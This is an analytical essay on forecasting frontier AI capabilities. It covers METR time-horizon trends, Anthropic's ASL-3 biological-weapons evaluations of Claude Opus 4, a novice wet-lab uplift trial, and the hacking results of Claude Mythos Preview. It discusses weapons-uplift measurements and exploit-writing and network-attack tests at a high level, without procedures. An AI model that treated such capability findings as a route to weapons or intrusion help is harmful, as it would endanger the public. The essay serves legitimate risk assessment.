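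Take Opus 4.5's horizon as roughly 5 hours in November 2025. By December 2026, 13 months later, a seven-month doubling gives $5 \times 2^{13/7} \approx 18$ hours. A four-month doubling gives $5 \times 2^{13/4} \approx 48$. METR's various fits cover an even wider range:

| Doubling time | Models and tasks behind the estimate | Horizon in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | since 2019 | 18 hours |
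| 165 days | since 2023, original tasks | 26 hours |
| 131 days | since 2023, revised tasks | 41 hours |
| 4 months | round figure | 48 hours |
| 109 days | since 2024, original tasks | 62 hours |
| 89 days | since 2024, revised tasks | 109 hours |

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

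A working week is about 40 hours, and the four-month line is at that level in November 2026. The seven-month line is then at 16 hours and doesn't reach 40 until August 2027. In March 2025, METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 56 minutes. Someone who extrapolated from there with the original seven-month doubling would have forecast 40 hours in about April 2028. The trend was useful as a warning of week-long tasks 20 months ahead, but its date for them was almost a year and a half too late.

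One outcome can't settle which rate is right, because the starting point is so uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Doubling every seven months from those two values gives a range of 10 to 44 hours by December 2026. The evidence for the faster rate comes more from the trend across all models since 2024 than from the November result.

### Where the test suite ran out of long tasks

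To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it passes. When a model passes nearly everything, the result depends on a handful of the longest tasks. The revised suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. METR (2026) acknowledged in a March note on its modelling assumptions that none of the tasks was longer than 30 hours.

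The limits of METR's revised suite showed almost at once. In February 2026 METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter described even the revised suite as nearly saturated. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above the old trend line, and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

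The seven-month line, starting from Opus 4.5, reaches 16 hours only in November 2026. Anyone using it to plan new tasks would have expected the suite to last six months longer than it did. METR could not reliably place the strongest models on its plot between May and the November update, which added much longer tasks. METR also never covered every model. A measurement takes at least one or two weeks, and in August METR still had no published horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

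The choice of curve matters more as fewer tasks are hard enough to challenge the models. METR's logistic curve has a single slope, so a few failures on very easy tasks make the whole curve shallower. This raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. For recent models, METR found that reasonable alternative curves reduce the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

The estimated doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), added the uncertainty in the human times to METR's analysis. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times never changed by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down on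 a log scale without changing its slope, but it does change the date when the line crosses a given level. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 changes the warning time by about five months.

The slope could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. The long tasks would then be harder than their times suggest, and horizons would have grown faster than the plot shows. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

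### Cotra's forecast and retraction

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted on 14 January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and her estimate was higher in case progress had sped up.

Cotra (2026) retracted her forecast on 5 March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She wrote that it already looked much too conservative, since Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. She didn't take that figure literally and put more weight on the raw results. METR's suite had 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026.

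On the November figures, she was right that 24 hours was too low, but she overcorrected. A working week is at the top of her January range and less than half of her March guess. Models newer than GPT-6 Astra could still narrow that gap, but closing it would take more than a doubling by the end of the year.

Cotra also doubted that the measure would keep its meaning for much longer tasks. An hour of debugging is hard to split between several people because each step depends on the last, but a project that would take one person several months divides much more easily. If agents can do week-long tasks and also manage the division of work, they might handle far larger projects without a much longer horizon on any single piece. She expected this to work only partly, since planning a clean division can itself take months. Even so, the danger could rise faster than a single agent's horizon suggests.

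### Forecasting agents from their release dates

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) made a forecast that is easier to check. They tested six forecasting methods on 38 earlier models and chose one that first predicts a model's Elo rating (a score based on which of two models' answers people prefer) from its release date, then predicts its benchmark score from that rating.

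Pimpale and colleagues forecast that at the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and that agents with little elicitation would solve 54%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% in November 2025, slightly below the first forecast, but it scored about 74% with a minimal scaffold, far above the second. The researchers had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out the gains from using more compute on each answer. Their larger error was to overestimate how much the score would depend on elaborate tools. A developer or attacker therefore needed less skill to get strong results than the forecast implied.

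### Errors in the trend and errors in using it

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd had made formal predictions of his own in August 2025, on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute:

| Measure | Todd's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
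| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | on track in October 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about progress than most of the panel. Most forecasters had expected an 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026, but models reached it in April.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a figure halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the new pace continued. He also misread how a steady gain in ability affects a percentage score. On a logistic curve, a gain that takes a model from 2% to 4% would take a model at 40% to about 58%.

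So Todd's large misses came mainly from discounting a trend that held. METR's seven-month line failed for a different reason, because even extending it faithfully gave a figure that was far too low. Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours by December is closer to the second case. It was very near the 26 hours implied by the 165-day doubling time in the data she had for models since 2023. Two weeks later, METR revised its tasks, and the same extrapolation gave 41 hours.

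But the fastest line was also inaccurate. Its 89-day doubling time gives 86 hours by November 2026, about twice the reported value, so discounting that rate would have worked better than accepting it. The hard part was deciding how far back the data should go, because several defensible choices gave forecasts that differed by a factor of six.

Forecasts can also fail when there is no obvious trend to extend, as happened with mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. He had given a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by December 2027,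 partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries. The FrontierMath scores were a useful warning, but few people saw them as one.

Some forecasts instead overestimated the pace of progress. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. He also found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Their predictions for the next six months would have been fairly accurate for the next six to 18 months.

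### Testing for an acceleration

Epoch AI's study of acceleration offers some help with choosing the data. To test eight curves as forecasts, Epoch AI fitted each one to the early part of the record, measured its error in predicting the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. On these measures, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

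A single straight line was the best fit only for the index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Models working on WeirdML get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained them for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it may have missed a real change.

The split suggests that when developers adopt a new training method, forecasters should fit a new line rather than average it with the old one. But no forecaster could have drawn the second line before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and Todd's experience shows how uncertain it still looked months later. The cause of the split is also less clear than the labels suggest, because developers started using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer at around the same time,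 and Epoch AI can't say which mattered most. If growth in either slows, the trend for reasoning models could slow too.

By late 2026 the ECI was at or above its faster trend of 14 points a year. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Starting from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, the faster trend reaches 166 in late September 2026. The trend for models without reasoning, 6 points a year, reaches 157 by the same date. *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, then reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, which is about six points above the faster trend, or more than five months ahead of it.

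The trend may be accelerating again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before. But a few months of high scores are weak evidence of a new trend, especially since the method of Ho and colleagues often raised false alarms.

Lee's figures also show that a single trend line can hide differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, while Fable 5.1 led the software version by 167 to 164. The software figure is probably the better guide for warnings about hacking.

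### Benchmark tasks and real work

A model with a time horizon of a working week can't necessarily replace an employee for a week. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that rank highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

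Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the extrapolations greatly exaggerate what models can do in practice. Naam compared 80% horizons inferred from ECI scores with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

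Those ratios are a strong objection to using the trend to predict when AI will automate whole jobs, but weaker evidence that the trend itself is wrong, because they compare different kinds of work. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR had already found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. How much this difference matters for safety depends on the harm. An exploit either works or fails, so hacking is fairly close to the tasks METR measures. A long covert operation that depends on judging people's reactions is much less like them, so METR's trend could predict that capability years too early.

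### How much data the trends rest on

Costa's audit examined whether public data can support such forecasts. It covered 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, chosen for importance rather than completeness. Training compute was available for 43 of them and a METR horizon for 26, but only seven had both. All 35 open-weight systems had compute estimates but no horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate.

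Seven systems are too few to reliably convert a compute threshold into a time horizon. It is also hard to tell how much of the trend depends on growing compute. If developers could no longer afford to expand their training runs, a line fitted to release dates would still predict rising time horizons, and the error would not be clear until several new models had been tested.

The record also depends heavily on METR. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 (73%) came from its revised time-horizon programme. Costa measures this concentration by adding up the squares of each source's share, which gives 0.542. The inverse is 1.85, so the record is slightly less diverse than one with two equally large sources. All 52 results share the same tasks and methods, so a flaw in those tasks could affect all of them. Independent measurements on different tasks would help expose such flaws, and new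 versions of a test need to overlap with old ones. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change in scale between METR's two versions would take about 31 models measured on both, but only seven are available.

The audit includes no time horizons for open-weight models, partly because it uses METR's revised results. METR had measured several open-weight models on the original tasks, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. But in January 2026 it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, and none of the 14 was open-weight.

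## Biological-weapons tests and the safeguards for Claude Opus 4

METR's trend line comes from dozens of models and hundreds of tasks that a computer can score. No comparable data exist for biological weapons. When Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, there was almost no record of people using AI to pursue such weapons. Because these events are so rare, even a record with no cases would have been little evidence that the model was safe. Anthropic therefore had to judge the danger mainly from tests of the model.

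Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All earlier Claude models had the baseline ASL-2 protections, which include training the model to refuse dangerous requests. A model reaches the ASL-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The ASL-4 threshold concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes. Anthropic focused on biology, where the worst outcome is a pandemic, and compared what people could do with the model's help to what they could do with the tools available in 2023.

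### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet. The others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, and the average score was 25% with the internet alone, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 (a less capable model released at the same time) and 63% with Claude Opus 4. Uplift is the ratio of the averages:

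$$\text{uplift} = \frac{\text{average score with the model}}{\text{average score without it}} \approx \frac{63}{25} \approx 2.5$$

Anthropic published uplift figures of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. The earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 1.53. In Anthropic's threat analysis, an uplift of 2.8 or less kept risk acceptable, and 5 or more would create significant additional risk.

Opus 4's uplift was below the lower line of 2.8, but the trial was too small to show this with any confidence. With a control score of 25%, plans would have to score 70% to reach that line. The Opus 4 group averaged 63%, and both groups' averages had a margin of error of 13 points either way. At the extremes of those margins, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 (50% against 38%) or as high as 6.3 (76% against 12%). The upper line was also too high for this trial, because even perfect plans would give an uplift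 of only 4 if the control group's true average is 25%.

Anthropic's other tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.8× or less acceptable, 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× |
| Two long virology tasks for AI agents | under 50% rules ASL-3 out, over 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | experts' average of 22.1% | above it |
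| Questions about biological weapons | better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Designing DNA that evades synthesis companies' screening | a complete, workable design | not reached |

The virology tasks were the most worrying because one score was above the threshold for ruling in ASL-3, although the model had five attempts in both cases. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks about problems in virology experiments and includes images, no longer distinguished between successive models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the experts' average, and Anthropic considered the test saturated. Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor on the weapons questions, though Anthropic doubted the reliability of the human grading.

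Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the models for three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Every participant in the planning trial made critical mistakes too.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

None of this established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic did not claim that it had. But its policy requires the higher standard both when a model reaches the threshold and, as Anthropic explained when it activated the new protections, when the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold. When a model fails a test, the result puts only a lower bound on its ability, so a score just under the line can't show that the model is far enough below the threshold. Anthropic judged an uplift of 2.53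 too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for ASL-3. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a provisional precaution and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, and ruled out the need for ASL-4 for both.

A rule like this gives earlier warnings than one that requires proof of danger. It also gives more false alarms, which are harder to identify afterwards because "we could not rule it out" can be true of a harmless model.

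Extrapolation also influenced the decision. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it decided the model did not need ASL-3 protections but that near-future models might. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then began putting the protections in place before it had a model that needed them. The trend it relied on was very short. Uplift in the planning trial rose by 1.0 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, and another gain of that size would have taken the next model to about 3.5, well past the lower line. But even a rough expectation was enough for Anthropic to have the safeguards ready on release day, which would not have been possible by testing the finished model alone.

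The main new protection was a set of classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check users' questions and the model's answers. They block a narrow class of weapons-related information, targeting long, step-by-step assistance and ignoring single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic reported that the classifiers needed only moderate extra computation and acknowledged that they would sometimes block legitimate questions. It also added more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, including limits on how fast data can leave its secure systems.

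OpenAI made much the same decision two months later for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, and activated the safeguards for that level. It did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is how the framework defines High. OpenAI used almost the same words in August for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, praised the approach in *Risky Business* as the kind of precaution that new technologies need.

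Within about three months, two leading developers had each raised an alarm because they could not rule out a danger. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, since both applied a similar precautionary rule to a similar threshold.

### What the experts expected

There were no incidents to study, but forecasters could still draw on the past by asking people who knew the field. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the VCT.

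*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* also reports when the participants expected AI to reach that level, and the median answer was after 2030. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME. In April 2025, two to four months after the participants answered, the institute and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention, found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the best of five teams of virologists.

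The virology forecasts were clearly wrong, and by much more than METR's seven-month trend line was on week-long tasks. The forecasters had no comparable line to extend, and many of them knew far more about laboratories than about the pace of AI. Testing the models was much more informative, since anyone who ran the VCT on the latest models in early 2025 would have seen how close they were.

It is unclear what a high score on the VCT implies about the risk of an attack. The fivefold rise in risk was itself a forecast about a kind of event that has rarely or never happened, and the people who made it had just misjudged the technology.

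### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether these models helped people in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Claude Opus 4 was available from the first day, and the models ran without their safety classifiers. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI.

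The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory and received objectives but no instructions. Even the list of supplies included irrelevant materials. After a warm-up exercise in measuring liquids, they could attempt four tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, all with harmless materials. The main measure, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

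Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference is not statistically significant, and the result is compatible with AI greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

The secondary results lean slightly the other way:

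- People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five separate tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was in cell culture, at 68.8% against 55.3% ($P = 0.059$). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%.
- A statistical model that pooled all the tasks, which Hong and colleagues chose after the trial, estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42. Its 95% credible interval, the range that the model considers 95% likely to contain the true effect, ran from 0.74 to 2.62.
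- More of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. On cell culture, they also succeeded about six days earlier.

The chat logs help explain the modest effect. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but the models frequently gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and reagents to choose for the assembly task, and novices often can't recognise such errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Heavier users of AI did no better at cell culture than lighter users.

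The trial's main weakness is low statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. At the success rate they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial also does not flatly contradict Anthropic's planning result, since Anthropic's uplift of 2.53 is just inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. But Anthropic's figure compares the quality of written plans, while the trial's compares the share of people who finished practical work. Anthropic itself had described text-based trials as much weaker proxies for real scenarios. Together, the results suggest that in mid-2025 AI helped people much more with writing plans than with carrying them out.

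Forecasters also mispredicted this trial. Experts had greatly underestimated how well AI would do on the VCT, a virology test, but they greatly overestimated how much it would help novices in the lab. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's outcome before they knew the result. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%.

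The new panel also put the baseline risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. The earlier panel had given the same figure before anyone knew that AI could match the virologists, which was expected to raise the risk to 1.5%. The comparison is rough because the panels had different members and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, but it is a reason to distrust the claimed fivefold increase. After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

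### Was the 2025 alarm false?

The argument that it was false rests on the trial's results. The ASL-3 threshold concerns significant help to people with basic technical training. The trial gave such people Opus 4, competing models, a free laboratory and eight weeks, and they did no better on the main measure than people with a search engine. On this view, Anthropic and OpenAI mistook good written answers for practical help.

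I would not go that far on the evidence, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial measured the average effect on novices, but an attack needs only one unusually capable group, which may spend years on it. Someone with partial training could also get more from the same answers because they would notice more of the mistakes. However, the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it split the work into separate tasks, so even success in it would not have shown that a novice could make a weapon.

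Others might call the alarm early, because the models were improving quickly and Opus 4 had done far better on the planning trial than its predecessor had three months earlier. By September 2026, according to its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic was treating that model as having reached its threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons. If that judgement is correct, the warning over Opus 4 came at most 16 months before a model reached the threshold. But it is Anthropic's own judgement, made under a policy designed to err on the side of caution, so it can't independently confirm the earlier one. A laboratory trial in which newer models clearly helped novices would be much better evidence.

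The remaining defence depends on the cost of error and does not require the warning to have been right. Safeguards are worth having if

$$p \times r \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the model really gives dangerous help, $L$ is the expected harm if it does, $r$ is the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and $c$ is what they cost. The first panel's estimates imply a large $L$. A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% in the annual risk of an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. Suppose there was only a 10% chance that Opus 4 was that dangerous, and that safeguards on this one model would prevent only a tenth of the harm. They would still save about 12 lives a year in expectation, for some extra computation and a few wrongly blocked questions.

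These inputs are very uncertain, and a large enough $L$ would justify restricting almost any model, whatever its test results. The argument is therefore much stronger for measures that impose little burden and can be reversed, as Anthropic's were meant to be, than for withholding a model altogether. It also assumes that attackers can't switch to an unprotected model of similar ability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, experts lowered their estimate of the risk back to 0.4% only if developers kept their weights private and guarded against attempts to bypass safeguards, and the law also required DNA synthesis companies to screen customers and orders.

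I think the best justification for the 2025 decision is the harm a mistake could cause. The warning was probably premature as a prediction about novices in a laboratory, but the trial was too small to establish that it was a false alarm.

### The thresholds in 2026

The harder judgement now is whether a model has crossed Anthropic's higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. In November 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post from that month, but doubted that such tests would detect a step change in advance.

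That doubt is reasonable, and Barnett and Thiergart had already raised it about periodic testing in general. Opus 4's results did provide an intermediate warning, with an uplift between 1.53 and Anthropic's thresholds. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), describes the general improvement from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview as worth several release cycles. A similar jump in biology could take a model from comfortably below a threshold to above it between two rounds of testing. Evaluators also lack the reference points for novel weapons that they had for Opus 4. They can compare a plan for a known agent with published science, but they can't safely make a new agent to find out whether its design works.

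Mowshowitz also objected to the threshold itself, which Anthropic had reworded by August to focus on whether a model could substitute for scarce human expertise. He thought this a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that one. A model might, for instance, make a new kind of weapon possible without replacing any particular expert.

Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, discusses Anthropic's disclosure of five cases of biological misuse. In one, a researcher was using a model to study how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic banned the accounts. Panjabi argues that little can be learned from such cases until someone establishes what the AI enabled the person to do. He also argues that the main barrier is still physical, since an attacker needs synthesised DNA, equipment and a laboratory.

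Panjabi would instead agree on specific triggers beforehand, as his team did with bird flu. When the virus infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia in 2023, the team had already decided that sustained spread between people would signal an emergency. It compared data from nearby hospitals with data from earlier years, found nothing unusual and did not alert the president. His triggers for AI include evidence that someone without advanced training used it to solve experimental problems that once required an expert, and an order to a synthesis company for a dangerous sequence that AI had designed.

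Repeating the trial with newer models would directly test whether that expertise barrier has been lost. Most forecasters who had seen the 2025 result expected only slow change. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. When asked to suppose that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they raised their median estimate of the annual outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.7%.

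## Claude Mythos Preview and the 2026 jump in hacking ability

Evaluators can let a model attack a simulated computer network and see how far it gets, whereas they can't let it help someone build a biological weapon. By early 2026 they had run enough of these simulated attacks to fit trend lines to the results, so when Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview that spring, there were earlier results to compare it with.

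### What the trends implied in early 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that models' 50% time horizon on cyber tasks was doubling about every eight months. The time horizon had grown from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI called eight months an upper bound, so the actual doubling time could be shorter.

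By February 2026 AISI had cut its internal estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024 at 80% success. It did not publish this estimate until May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, applied METR's method with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

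These rates produce very different horizons after a year but similar ones after two months, the time between Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Over two months, a three-hour horizon grows to about 3.6 hours if it doubles every eight months and to about 4.0 hours if it doubles every 4.7 months.

Earlier Claude models were also clearly weak at writing exploits, the code an attacker needs to take advantage of a vulnerability (a flaw in software). In March, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for flaws it had found in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts.

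Other tests were already more worrying. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) described agents built on GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 that wrote more than 40 exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four. Heelan concluded in January that a group's hacking capacity would soon depend on how much AI output it could generate rather than how many hackers it employed. OpenAI then classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity, a step that Irregular's *Offense at Scale* describes as precautionary. A model's success at writing exploits depends heavily on the target and the setup, as the gap between Heelan's results and the Firefox results illustrates.

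### What the tests of Mythos Preview found

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of the model on 24 February and announced it on 7 April. The main comparisons with Opus 4.6, the best previous Claude model, were these:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws in open-source software (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |
| Working exploits for Firefox flaws | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |
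| AISI's 32-step network attack, average steps completed | 16 | 22 |
| The same attack, completed in full | never | 3 of 10 attempts |

The Firefox result is the most dramatic and needs the most careful interpretation. Anthropic's system card explains that the test left out the browser's process sandbox and some of its other defences. Almost all of the 181 successes also relied on the same two flaws. Mythos Preview still beat earlier models when Anthropic removed those two. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably.

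Older tests had become too easy to be much help. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, in each of ten tries. Anthropic therefore had the model search real software for unreported flaws, which it could not have memorized from its training data. Carlini and colleagues say that it found and exploited such flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that was 27 years old. They counted thousands more that the model rated high or critical in severity. Professional reviewers checked 198 of its reports and gave exactly the same severity rating in 89% of cases.

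Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. It attributes the model's hacking skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so a developer could produce a dangerous hacking model without intending to.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it could describe very few of its findings because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. Independent results therefore matter more. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It failed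 a second simulation involving industrial equipment, where it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections. AISI tested a newer version of the model within weeks, and it completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. That is still a serious ability, since many real networks are weakly defended.

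### How far above the trend it was

AISI found that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, were well above its trend lines, but it couldn't say by how much. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that take an expert more than eight hours, on every attempt, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. This result can only be loosely compared with the four hours implied by Lyptus's figures, because the two groups used different tasks, but no published doubling rate is nearly fast enough to explain the difference.

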